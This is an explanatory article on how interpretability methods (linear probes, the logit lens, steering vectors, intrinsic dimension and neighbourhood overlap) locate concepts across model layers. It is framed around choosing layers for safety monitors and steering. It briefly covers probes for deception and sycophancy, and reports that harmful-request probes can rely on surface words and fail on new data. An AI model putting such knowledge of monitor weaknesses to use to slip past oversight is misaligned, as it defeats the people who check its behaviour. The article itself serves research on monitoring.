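# Where safety-relevant concepts appear across the layers of language, vision and protein models

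## What does it mean for a concept to appear at a layer, and how is it measured?

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of processing steps called layers. Along the way, it computes intermediate vectors of numbers that carry information about abstract properties of the input, such as whether a sentence is true, whether a request is harmful, or which family a protein belongs to. These properties are easier to extract at some layers than at others. A depth profile is a curve showing how a measured quantity, such as a classifier's accuracy, changes from the first layer to the last. Researchers have measured depth profiles in language models, which predict text, in vision models, which classify or generate images, and in protein models, which learn from amino acid sequences.

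Two safety tools depend on knowing where concepts appear across a model's layers. A monitor can read the model's internal vectors as it runs and flag risky inputs or outputs. A steering vector is a direction that engineers add to the internal vectors to change what the model does. Engineers have to choose a layer for either tool, and the right choice depends partly on what "the concept appears at layer 14" means. Researchers use that phrase for at least three different findings.

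### Layers, activations and relative depth

Most current language and protein models, and many vision models, are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (pieces of words, amino acids, parts of an image) and turns each token into a vector. Each layer, also called a block, then updates every vector in two steps. An attention step moves information between token positions, and a small feed-forward network processes each position separately. The vector at a given position after a given layer is called the activation there. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) studied five language models, each with 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers.

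A transformer layer adds to the vector it receives. If h_ℓ is the activation entering a layer and F_ℓ is what the layer computes from it, the next activation is

h_(ℓ+1) = h_ℓ + F_ℓ(h_ℓ).

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. It is the original token vector plus the outputs of all layers so far. A layer's output stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it, which is one reason neighbouring layers tend to give similar measurements. The vector has the same number of dimensions at every layer, so researchers can apply the same measurement or intervention at each one.

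Models differ in their number of layers, so comparisons between them use relative depth. *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues, 2023) defines this as the block number divided by the total number of blocks. Layer 14 of a 32-layer model has a relative depth of 14/32, or about 44%, the same as layer 35 of an 80-layer model.

Papers number their layers differently, so the same layer number may not refer to the same point in a model. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, count from 0 and place layer 14 of 32 at 44% of the depth. Counted from 1, that layer is the fifteenth block, at 47%. Other papers use 0 for the token vectors that enter the first block, so their layer 14 is the output of the fourteenth block. Valeriani and colleagues record activations after the first normalisation step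 inside each block, before most of the block's computation. An error of one layer shifts the relative depth by about 3 percentage points in a 32-layer model and by about 8 in Valeriani and colleagues' smallest protein model, which has 12 blocks. A gap of a few points between two papers may therefore come only from differences in how they number layers or where they record activations.

### Three meanings of "appears"

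A concept such as truth can appear at a layer in three senses. It is *readable* if a classifier that receives only that layer's activations can tell true statements from false ones. It is *output-aligned* if the model's final output step, applied directly to those activations, already favours a fitting token, such as "true" over "false". It is *causal* if changing those activations along a direction associated with truth changes what the model does.

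A concept can be readable long before it is output-aligned. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) applied the output step of the language model GPT-Neo-2.7B to its middle layers and got no interpretable predictions before layer 21. They got sensible predictions from earlier layers when they first passed the activations through a learned linear correction, which shows that the information was present there in a form the output step could not use.

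A classifier may also find information that the model does not use. The review *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes experiments in which Elazar and colleagues removed a property, such as part of speech, from a language model's activations by repeatedly training a linear classifier for the property and deleting the direction it used. Removing properties that a classifier could read very well did not always make the model's predictions much worse. However, Belinkov also cites work by Giulianelli and colleagues in which adjusting activations with a classifier's help improved the model's performance on subject-verb agreement, which suggests that the model did use the information the classifier had found.

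The best layer for steering a model's behaviour can differ from the best layer for detecting a concept. Later layers can build on a change made early, whereas a classifier at the same depth can use only what the model has computed so far. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) studied deception, sycophancy and awareness of high stakes in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and found that steering can work best at a much earlier layer than detection. Different ways of measuring where a concept appears do sometimes agree, however. According to *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), output alignment predicts where steering works.

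### Probes: testing what is readable

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that predicts a property from activations. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the method on image networks and compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a system. They trained the probes separately, without changing the network.

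In their results for ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probe's error fell from 94% after the first residual block to 31% after the sixteenth. A linear probe measures how accessible information is, so its error can fall even though, by a theorem of information theory, no layer can hold more information about an image's class than the layer before it. The raw pixels contain everything needed to recognise a lion, but no weighted sum of pixel values will do it. Deeper layers rearrange the information until a weighted sum is enough.

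Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, gives a typical recipe for a safety probe:

1. Run the model on labelled prompts, some harmful and some harmless, and record the residual stream after one layer.
2. Reduce the activations at the different token positions to one vector per prompt. Tsatsos averages over the last eight tokens.
3. Rescale each coordinate to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that none dominates merely because its values are large.
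4. Fit a logistic regression. It finds weights w and an offset b such that the score w·x + b is high for harmful prompts and low for harmless ones.
5. Score prompts that the probe has not seen, and repeat the procedure at the other layers.

The second step, pooling across tokens, varies a lot between papers. Sadeghi and Becker read only the last token. Bajwa and Poesio compared the last token, the average over tokens and a learned weighting, and found that the best choice depends on the behaviour and the data. So two depth profiles of the same model can differ only because the tokens were pooled differently.

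A common measure of a probe's performance is the AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Suppose a probe gives three harmful prompts scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two harmless ones scores of 0.5 and 0.1. The harmful prompt scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. Because the AUROC doesn't require a cut-off between "harmful" and "harmless", it is convenient for comparing probes whose scores lie on different scales. However, a high AUROC does not guarantee that the cut-off a working monitor needs, if chosen on old data, will suit new data.

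The main alternative to logistic regression is the difference of means, which is the average activation of the positive examples minus that of the negative ones. It requires computing only two averages, but it doesn't account for how much the examples within each class vary. In an invented example with two coordinates, true and false statements differ on average by 2 units along the first coordinate and 1 along the second. Within each class, the variance is 4 along the first and 0.25 along the second, and the coordinates are uncorrelated. The difference of means is (2, 1). The best linear classifier for normally distributed classes divides each difference by the variance, which gives (0.5, 4), so the second, less noisy coordinate gets eight times the weight of the first. This classifier has an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.81 for the difference of means.

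Real activations have thousands of correlated coordinates, so the calculation uses the full covariance matrix, but the same principle applies. The direction that best separates two groups can differ from the direction between their means.

### The logit lens: testing output alignment

At the end of a language model, the output step normalises the last activation and multiplies it by a matrix W_U, the unembedding. The result is one number, a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Since the last activation is h_ℓ plus the updates of all later layers, one can ask what the model would predict if those updates were zero:

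LogitLens(h_ℓ) = LayerNorm(h_ℓ) · W_U.

The method dates from 2020 and needs no labels or training. It was first tried on GPT-2, where the predictions approach the final answer fairly steadily from layer to layer.

The lens can mislead on other models. Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top token was often the input token. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens systematically favoured some vocabulary items over others, with a bias of 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differ by 0.0068 bits. Part of the reason is that a model represents the same feature differently at different depths, so the output step decodes earlier layers incorrectly. Their remedy, the tuned lens, applies a linear map and an offset to h_ℓ before the output step, trained separately for each layer to reproduce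 the model's final prediction.

A blank result from the logit lens is therefore weak evidence that a concept is absent. The lens also works only for concepts that some token expresses, such as "Paris", so it can miss a concept like "this request is part of a fraud", which has no obvious token.

### Steering: testing causal effect

In its simplest form, steering adds a direction w, scaled to length one, to the activation during a run:

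h → h + a·‖h‖·w,

where ‖h‖ is the length of the activation and a sets the strength. The experimenter then compares the model's behaviour with and without the addition.

A large enough intervention along almost any direction will change the model's output, so a fair comparison of directions has to hold the intervention's size constant. Bajwa and Poesio scale each direction so that one unit moves the average example without the behaviour onto the average example with it. Sadeghi and Becker instead compare directions at the same level of damage, measured by how far the intervention shifts the model's next-token predictions on neutral sentences.

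With this method they tested a range of directions between the variance-adjusted classifier and the plain difference of means, in three models from different developers. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of means than the best direction for probing in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The invented example above suggests why. The classifier's direction (0.5, 4) almost ignores the first coordinate, where the two classes lie furthest apart, so adding it barely moves a "false" activation towards the "true" ones.

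This is a strong tendency with known exceptions. For deception and high stakes, Bajwa and Poesio also found that logistic regression was better at detecting the concept and the difference of means was better at steering. They found the reverse for sycophancy, which they attribute partly to the data. They also measured steering in two ways, by how the model's perception of a text changed and by whether its own output showed the behaviour. On some tasks the two measures disagreed outright, so any claim that a layer "steers best" needs to state which measure was used.

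### Intrinsic dimension and neighbourhood overlap

Unlike probing, measuring intrinsic dimension does not require anyone to choose a concept and label examples of it. Intrinsic dimension is the smallest number of coordinates needed to describe a cloud of points locally. For example, a rolled-up sheet of paper sits in three-dimensional space, but two coordinates are enough to locate a point on it. The activations that Cheng and colleagues measured have 4,096 coordinates but an intrinsic dimension on the order of ten.

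The usual estimator is TwoNN, short for "two nearest neighbours", which Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, introduced. For each point, take the distance r₁ to its nearest neighbour and r₂ to its second nearest, and form the ratio μ = r₂/r₁. The volume of a ball of radius r in d dimensions grows as r^d. The shell between the two neighbours therefore has μ^d − 1 times the volume of the ball that reaches the first. If the points are about equally dense over this short range, the distribution of that volume ratio does not depend on the density, and the share of points with a ratio of at most μ is

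F(μ) = 1 − μ^(−d).

This is a Pareto law, and its exponent d is the intrinsic dimension. Taking logarithms gives −ln(1 − F) = d · ln μ, a straight line through the origin with slope d.

For example, if we sample five points from a larger cloud and sort them by μ, each point's F is its rank divided by five.

| Point | r₁ | r₂ | μ | F | ln μ | −ln(1 − F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.10 | 0.2 | 0.095 | 0.223 |
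| B | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.30 | 0.4 | 0.262 | 0.511 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.60 | 0.6 | 0.470 | 0.916 |
| D | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.20 | 0.8 | 0.788 | 1.609 |
| E | 0.4 | 1.4 | 3.50 | 1.0 | 1.253 | infinite |

Point E drops out because its last value is infinite. The best line through the origin and the other four points has slope 2.0, so the cloud is locally about two-dimensional. Five points are far too few in practice. For thousands of points, *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026) sets out a shortcut in which the dimension d is roughly ln 2 divided by the natural logarithm of the median ratio. A median of 1.41 means about two dimensions and a median of 1.035 means about twenty, since in high dimensions the second neighbour is hardly further away than the first. The software paper *intRinsic* (2021) also describes a maximum-likelihood estimate that can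 replace the line fit.

Facco and colleagues tested the method on data of known dimension. It estimated 2.01 dimensions for a rolled-up two-dimensional sheet and 13.91 for a 14-dimensional cube. For a 20-dimensional cloud with many extreme outliers, it estimated only 6.05. Discarding the 10% of points with the largest ratios raised that estimate to 22.16, and they made this their standard procedure.

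Noise also makes the estimated dimension depend on the scale, because a slightly fuzzy sheet has more than two dimensions when examined closely enough. Valeriani and colleagues address this by keeping only a quarter of their data, which moves neighbours further apart. Cheng and colleagues use GRIDE, an extension that compares more distant neighbours. Averaging activations over token or image positions lowers the estimate, though Valeriani and colleagues found in a test on an image network that the profile kept its shape. The position of a peak or dip is therefore safer to compare across papers than its height.

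A low or high dimension does not reveal which property the activations encode. Neighbourhood overlap helps to fill that gap. For N examples, let A_ij(l) be 1 if example j is among the k nearest neighbours of example i at layer l, and 0 otherwise. The overlap between layers l and m is

χ(l, m) = (1/N) Σ_i (1/k) Σ_j A_ij(l) · A_ij(m),

the average share of neighbours that an example keeps from one layer to the other. If ten neighbours count and seven are the same on average, the overlap is 0.7. A low value between consecutive layers marks a place where the network is reorganising its representation.

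We can test for a concept by replacing A_ij(m) with 1 whenever examples i and j have the same label. The overlap is then the share of an example's neighbours that have its label, and it works as a probe that needs no training. Its chance level depends on the labels. Valeriani and colleagues used 300 image classes with 300 images each, so a random neighbour has the same label about 0.3% of the time, and an overlap of 10% would be far above chance. The measure suits some models less well. Cheng and colleagues could not interpret the overlap between layers in their language models, so they relied on a measure of neighbour ranks instead.

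### What a high probe score leaves open

A probe with enough capacity can learn a task by itself, with little help from the model. To test for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. A probe can solve this control task only by memorising the labels. Its selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. In predicting parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe reached 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored about the same on the real task, 97.3%, but reached 92.8% on the control, a selectivity of only 4.5.

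Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can reverse their order. ELMo's first layer had slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe to memorise.

Control tasks are still used, but high selectivity is weaker evidence that activations genuinely encode a property than the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) suggests. Random labels break every link between the activations and the property, including links through a third feature, so a probe that relies on a correlated feature easily passes the test. Probes for harmful requests may rely on little more than telltale words, and *False Sense of Security* (2025) found that near-perfect probes failed on new datasets.

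A more targeted control holds fixed the feature suspected of explaining a probe's score. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict which activations from a model's written reasoning can help it answer directly. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. To control for this, the study shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in its main analysis beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 AUROC in one model and 0.26 in the other. Position therefore can't fully explain the probes' scores, though other correlated features would each need their own control.

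Belinkov adds in a review that a probe's score means little without points of comparison, such as a simpler representation or a network with random weights. Alain and Bengio found that even random layers can improve the score. In an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, the early layers alone cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%.

Even a sound probe may fail to single out a layer. Sadeghi and Becker tested ten depths in each of their three models. In every model, the AUROC at the layer they had fixed in advance, averaged over concepts, was within 0.004 of the best layer's. When AUROC varies so little with depth, the highest-scoring layer is largely an accident of the sample. Tsatsos selected the best layer of Llama-3.1-8B eight times, leaving out a different group of prompts each time, and the selected layer ranged from 12 to 23, a span of more than a third of the network's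 depth. In such cases, reporting the range of layers that score about as well as the best one is more accurate than reporting the best layer alone.

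## How does abstraction change with depth in language models?

Early evidence of how abstraction changes with depth came from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019), Tenney, Das and Pavlick reported that BERT's layers seemed to follow the order of steps in older language software, with parts of speech first, then grammatical structure, then relations of meaning such as who did what to whom.

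BERT learned by masked training, filling in hidden words from the text on both sides. Most later models learn by autoregressive training, predicting the next token from the ones before it. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, proposed that these models work in four overlapping stages:

1. *Detokenization*: the first layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names.
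2. *Feature engineering*: up to about the halfway point, layers build features of the text but make little progress towards a next-token prediction.
3. *Prediction ensembling*: many components jointly turn those features into candidates for the next token.
4. *Residual sharpening*: the last layers remove features that are no longer useful and adjust the final probabilities.

### Removing and swapping layers

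Lad and colleagues identified these stages by deleting one layer or swapping two neighbouring layers in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, which had 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They then compared each altered model's next-token predictions with those of the intact model.

The damaged models generally kept 72 to 95% of the original prediction accuracy. The first layer was the main exception. Without it, the models spread their predictions over many tokens. Swapping the last two layers did similar harm to Pythia models but much less to GPT-2. In the middle of the network, swapping two layers did less damage than deleting one.

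Lad and colleagues suspect that the residual stream explains much of this robustness. Every layer's output remains available to all later layers, so a network contains many short paths that can substitute for one another. If deleting layer 14 barely changes the output, the model probably doesn't compute anything important only in that layer. However, the test averages over a million tokens of ordinary text, so a layer could look dispensable even if it matters a great deal for a rare concept.

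The evidence for the stages is uneven. It is fairly direct for detokenization. Attention to the previous five tokens is strongest in the early layers, and in Pythia-2.8B one attention head in layer 2 moves information from the earlier pieces of a word to its last piece. For feature engineering, Lad and colleagues rely largely on other researchers' probing and intervention experiments. In their own logit-lens test, the models make little progress towards their final prediction during this stage. They also warn that the boundaries between stages are fuzzy and that particular kinds of token may be processed differently.

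### The intrinsic-dimension peak

Cheng and colleagues found a more measurable feature of the middle layers by estimating the intrinsic dimension of the last token's activations at every layer of OPT-6.7B, Llama-3-8B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B and Mistral-7B. They used 50,000 sequences of 20 tokens from each of three text collections (novels, Wikipedia articles and the Pile, a mixture of web pages, code and books).

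In four of the models, a phase of high dimension starts at about layer 6 or 7 and mostly ends by layer 20 (roughly 20% to 63% of the depth). In OPT, it runs from about layer 17 to layer 23 (53% to 72%). All five models also have a second peak near the end, which is usually smaller than the first but equally high in OLMo.

The start and end of the main peak depend on a convention. Cheng and colleagues placed the end at the inflection point after the maximum and the start at about the same height on the way up, so "layer 7 to layer 20" is approximate. The overall shape is more robust. It hardly changed when they doubled or halved the number of neighbours in the estimate, and sequences of 128 tokens gave very similar results in the two models they tested.

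Two controls suggest that the peak comes from processing language and not from the architecture. Untrained models had no peak. The dimension also stayed low at every layer when the text's tokens were shuffled, which keeps the word frequencies but destroys grammar and meaning.

The peak also tended to start earlier in models that predicted text better. Across 15 combinations of model and text collection, the rank correlation between the start of the peak and the prediction error was 0.65. The peak also tended to be higher when prediction error was lower, but this correlation (−0.46) could be due to chance (p = 0.09). The 15 points come from only five models, one of which has an unusually late peak, so they are weak evidence for a general rule.

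To find out whether the peak layers hold different information from the layers around them, Cheng and colleagues used a measure called information imbalance. For each of N sequences, it takes the nearest neighbour at layer A and looks up how that neighbour ranks by distance at layer B:

Δ(A → B) = (2/N) · (average rank at B of the nearest neighbour at A).

Δ is close to 0 when both layers arrange the sequences in the same way (an average rank close to 1) and about 1 when the arrangements are unrelated (an average rank of about N/2). With 10,000 sequences, a Δ of 0.1 means an average rank of 500. Δ can change depending on which layer is used to predict the other, since A can predict the neighbours at B even when B predicts those at A poorly.

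Δ from the peak layers to the first layer is high, meaning that two sequences that are nearest neighbours at the peak are typically far apart in the first layer. By the peak, the model has therefore stopped grouping texts by whatever made their initial vectors similar.

### What becomes readable at the peak

Cheng and colleagues then trained probes at every layer for seven tasks. Five come from a standard set of tests of sentence representations. The other two, toxicity and sentiment, are more relevant to content filtering.

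| Task | What the probe has to decide | How accuracy changes with depth |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | How many tokens the sentence has | Falls sharply from about the start of the peak |
| Word content | Which of 1,000 words the sentence contains | Falls after the first few layers, then partly recovers after the peak |
| Bigram shift | Whether two neighbouring words have changed places | Reaches or nears its ceiling within the peak |
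| Odd man out | Whether a random noun or verb has replaced the original | Reaches or nears its ceiling within the peak |
| Coordination inversion | Whether two joined clauses are in the wrong order | Reaches or nears its ceiling within the peak |
| Sentiment | Whether a film review is positive | Reaches its ceiling within the peak |
| Toxicity | Whether an online comment is toxic | Reaches its ceiling within the peak |

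OPT is the most informative case because its peak starts about ten layers later than the other models' peaks, and its probes for grammar and meaning also reach their best accuracy later. This suggests that the changes are tied to the peak rather than to a fixed depth. OLMo fits this pattern less well, since some of its probes reach their best accuracy only around its second peak.

Probe accuracy for grammar, meaning, sentiment and toxicity rises with depth and then stays roughly constant through the later layers, and the peak marks where this plateau begins. The sentiment and toxicity probes are linear, but the five sentence tasks used small nonlinear probes, so scores on those tasks are weaker evidence that the information is easy to extract. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the changes they found coincide in depth but do not establish that one causes the other. Valeriani and colleagues,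 using different methods, place the richest meaning in the dip after the peak.

### Middle layers on embedding tasks

An embedding is a vector that represents a whole text, so software can sort, group or compare texts by comparing their vectors. People usually take it from a model's last layer. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested this choice of layer on 32 tasks from a public benchmark, covering classification, clustering and reordering search results. Their models included Pythia, Llama 3, BERT and Mamba, a state-space model that processes text through a running summary instead of attention.

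In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. *Does Representation Matter?* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by the same group, reports average scores for three models. Using the best layer instead of the last raised the average from 49.8% to 53.3% in Pythia-410M, from 46.9% to 50.9% in Mamba-130M, and from 64.7% to 66.8% in LLM2Vec-8B, a language model adapted for producing embeddings.

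The same paper reports that the last layer was not the best in 96.6% of tasks for Pythia-410M. Chance alone would give almost the same figure. The model has 24 layers, so if all of them were equally good and only noise separated them, a layer other than the last would still be best in 23 of 24 cases, or 96%. Picking the best of many layers after seeing the scores also inflates the gain over the last layer. The average score at each depth is stronger evidence. It rises towards the middle and falls before the end in all three model types that Skean and colleagues plot.

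This need not contradict the plateau in Cheng and colleagues' probes, because the two tests measure different things. A trained probe can pick out one useful direction and ignore the rest of the activation. Clustering compares whole vectors, so whatever the last layers add to predict the next token interferes with the comparison. A concept can therefore stay readable through the last layer even as the whole vector becomes a worse description of the text.

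### Matrix-based entropy

To explain why middle layers do well, Skean and colleagues measured how widely each layer spreads its activations. Let Z be a matrix whose rows are the activations of the tokens in a prompt, and let K = ZZᵀ, the table of dot products between every pair of rows. Divide each eigenvalue of K by the sum of all the eigenvalues, so that the results p₁, p₂, … add up to 1. Matrix-based entropy of order α is

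S_α(Z) = (1/(1 − α)) · log Σᵢ pᵢ^α,

and in the limit α → 1, which Skean and colleagues mostly use, it becomes the familiar −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ. With natural logarithms, e^S can be read as an effective number of directions.

Suppose a prompt has three tokens whose activations have length 1. If the activations are all at right angles to each other, the eigenvalues are 1, 1 and 1, the entropy is ln 3, and the effective number of directions is 3. If two tokens share the same activation and the third is at right angles to it, the eigenvalues are 2, 1 and 0, the entropy falls to 0.64, and the effective number of directions falls to 1.9.

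Low entropy has other causes too, such as one token being much longer than the rest. If one of the three tokens at right angles in the earlier example were ten times as long, the eigenvalues would be 100, 1 and 1, and the effective number of directions would drop to 1.1, even though no token repeats another and no information has been lost. A dip in this measure shows that a few directions dominate, but showing that the model has discarded anything requires further evidence.

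Skean and colleagues compared entropy across the layers of three small models on Wikipedia text. It dips strongly at mid-depth in Pythia-410M, stays high throughout BERT-base, and follows a flatter curve in Mamba-370M than in Pythia. Skean and colleagues attribute Pythia's dip to autoregressive training, arguing that BERT has less need to compress because it can see all tokens at once. The comparison can't establish this because the models differ in architecture, data and training, and Mamba is also autoregressive. A similar contrast between image models is stronger evidence for their explanation.

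Within layers, they found that entropy falls mainly where a layer's output is added to the residual stream, while the outputs themselves are only mildly compressed. Replacing more and more tokens in the prompt with copies of a single token lowered entropy most in the middle layers, and inserting random tokens raised it most in the first few.

The dip in entropy and the peak in intrinsic dimension can occur at the same depth. In Pythia-410M, entropy dips around the middle and intrinsic dimension peaks at layer 12 of 24. These results are compatible because Skean and colleagues measure entropy across the tokens within one prompt, whereas Cheng and colleagues measure dimension across the last tokens of different prompts. One plausible reading is that in the middle layers the tokens of a text come to share a description of it, while the descriptions of different texts vary in more ways. Whether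 the middle layers compress or expand therefore depends on what is being compared.

It is less certain whether the compression improves performance. In the 2024 paper, lower entropy in the later layers of Llama-3-8B correlated with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects (correlation −0.43). Mamba2-8B showed no such relationship, but it scored only 26.8% on the exam, and guessing gives about 25%, so there was almost no performance for entropy to predict. The averages also hide variation between prompts. On a set of medical questions, prompts fell into two separate groups by entropy in the middle layers of transformers, and prompt length, complexity and overlap with the training data did not explain the split.

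### Matching layers in different models

Cheng and colleagues used information imbalance to test whether the middle layers of their five models hold the same abstract information. They found close agreement wherever two models' peaks intersect, but the agreement is sometimes asymmetric. The peak layers of Pythia and OPT, which have the highest dimensions, predict the neighbours in other models better than those models predict theirs.

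Wolfram and Schein (2025) ran a much larger comparison in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, using 24 models of 1 to 70 billion parameters from five developers. They recorded the last token's activation at every layer for 2,048 web texts. They then computed the neighbourhood overlap between each layer of one model and each layer of another, using ten neighbours per text.

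One example is an article about ice climbing. When Llama-3.1-8B's layer 10 is compared with Gemma-2-9B's layer 20, seven of the article's ten nearest neighbours are the same, while chance would give about 0.05. At layer 30 of the Llama model, all ten neighbours are different from those at layer 10, and six of them match layer 40 of the Gemma model. So each model rearranges the texts from layer to layer, and the two models go through similar arrangements in the same order.

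Agreement between models does not guarantee that a layer is abstract. At the earlier layers, many of the texts that both models placed near the climbing article end with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter. Wolfram and Schein found no such superficial similarity at the later layers, though they say there may be one.

Across all pairs of models, the most similar layers lie at roughly the same relative depth, but the match can be loose. In the example above, layer 10 of 32 (31% depth) matches layer 20 of Gemma's 42 (48%). Wolfram and Schein's significance test is also lenient. When it compares an 80-layer model with a 32-layer one, it counts layers 16 to 64 of the larger model as corresponding to layer 16 of the smaller. Every pair of models passed, which is stronger evidence that similar layers occur in the same order across models than that they occur at the same percentage depth.

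The comparison of Llama-3.1-70B with Mistral-7B suggests one reason why layers at the same relative depth correspond only roughly across models. Llama has 80 layers and Mistral has 32, yet their early layers match almost one to one, and most of Llama's extra layers are in the middle. If early processing takes a fixed number of layers, it takes up a smaller share of a deeper network, so matching layers by relative depth will misalign the early ones.

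The two studies differ on where models are most alike. Cheng and colleagues found the most similarity at the peak, with some outside it. Wolfram and Schein found that matching layers are about equally similar at all depths. They used longer texts, a different distance measure and ten neighbours instead of one, and any of these could account for the difference. The overlap fell when they gave one model English book passages and the other German translations, but the middle layers still resembled one another more than they resembled early or late layers. We would expect this if the middle layers depend less on the particular words.

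### Brain responses to language

Activations from language models can predict brain activity in people who listen to the same words, and middle layers usually do this better than the last layer. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello, 2026) examines whether the dimension peak explains this.

They used fMRI recordings, which track blood flow, from three people who had each heard about 20 hours of podcast stories. They also used ECoG recordings, from electrodes placed directly on the brain, of nine people who had heard a 30-minute podcast. For each layer of a model, they fitted a linear map from its activations to the brain response and tested the map on recordings not used to fit it. The table gives the layer with the highest intrinsic dimension and the layers that best predicted each kind of recording.

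| Model | Layers | Highest dimension | Best for fMRI | Best for ECoG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 12 | 9 (75%) | 8 (67%) | 9 (75%) |
| OPT-1.3B | 24 | 15 (63%) | 17 (71%) | 15 (63%) |
| OPT-13B | 40 | 25 (63%) | 29 (73%) | 24 (60%) |
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 4 (33%) | 4 (33%) | 6 (50%) |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 12 (50%) | 12 (50%) | 11 (46%) |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 13 (41%) | 14 (44%) | 11 (34%) |

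In the table, the layer that best predicts brain activity is never more than four layers from the layer where dimension peaks. The position of the peak also varies between model families. OPT-125M and Pythia-160M both have 12 layers, but the peak is three quarters of the way through OPT-125M and a third of the way through Pythia-160M. Using experiments on Pythia to choose a layer by percentage depth could therefore miss the peak in OPT.

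Some neuroscientists have proposed that models resemble the brain because both predict upcoming words. To test this, Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello used a tuned lens to estimate how well each layer predicts the next token. In the language models, prediction improved up to the last layer, but the match with the brain peaked earlier. In an analysis of the fMRI data that also included three speech models, a one-standard-deviation increase in intrinsic dimension was associated with a 0.63 increase in the brain match. Once they accounted for dimension, next-token prediction had almost no effect. In the ECoG data, both had an effect, but the effect of dimension was roughly four times as large.

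High dimension alone does not produce the match with fMRI responses. In the same study, Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello built random features of the words, with no learned knowledge of language, and raised their dimension above 150. The correlation between these features and the fMRI responses levelled off at about 0.04, while the best model layers exceeded 0.1 with a lower dimension. The researchers conclude that the peak in dimension reflects rich linguistic features.

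They also tested the link by fine-tuning layer 9 of WavLM-base-plus, a speech audio model, to predict each person's fMRI responses. This improved the brain match, as expected, and also raised the layer's intrinsic dimension and the accuracy with which a linear map could recover the current word's meaning. The test covered only this speech model, the one in which dimension and brain match had been unrelated before fine-tuning, so it does not establish the same effect in text models.

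In a further control, they fine-tuned the same layer to reproduce the activations of Llama-3-8B instead. The brain match and the information about word meaning again increased, but the intrinsic dimension did not. A layer can evidently gain semantic content without a rise in intrinsic dimension. The peak therefore helps locate abstract layers in a trained language model, but it is a poor measure of how much meaning a layer contains.

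Vector size is a known confound when comparing brain alignment between models, because a linear map with more inputs can fit more. The review *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by Lin and colleagues in which the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed after a correction for vector size. Vector size can't explain how alignment changes with depth within a model, because every layer has vectors of the same size.

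### What the late layers do

The change from describing the text to predicting the next token can be abrupt. *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* (Cheng and Antonello, 2024) found that layer 17 of 24 in OPT-1.3B best matches brain activity, and that the error in next-token prediction starts to fall steeply at the same layer. The change is more gradual in Pythia.

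Lad and colleagues traced the second half of the process to individual neurons in the feed-forward networks. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, and multiplying that vector by the unembedding matrix W_U gives its direct effect on every token's logit. They call a neuron a prediction neuron if it strongly raises the logits of a small set of tokens, and a suppression neuron if it strongly lowers them. Prediction neurons appear from about the midpoint of the model and are most common around 85% of the way through. Suppression neurons outnumber them in the last few layers.

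These neurons work in groups. Lad and colleagues trained probes on GPT-2 XL's neuron activity to predict whether the next token would be "-ing". Probes that read several neurons did better than those that read only one, and sometimes better than the model's own prediction. This fits the tolerance for deleted layers, since removing one member of a large group seldom changes the combined result.

It also helps explain why probes for word content partly recover after the dimension peak, because the model has to settle on particular words again. Cheng and colleagues cite work by two other groups, which found that late layers approximate one another better than earlier ones do, and that removing late layers reduces performance less, as long as the last one stays. Wolfram and Schein likewise found that the late layers of Llama-3.1-70B and Mistral-7B all look rather alike.

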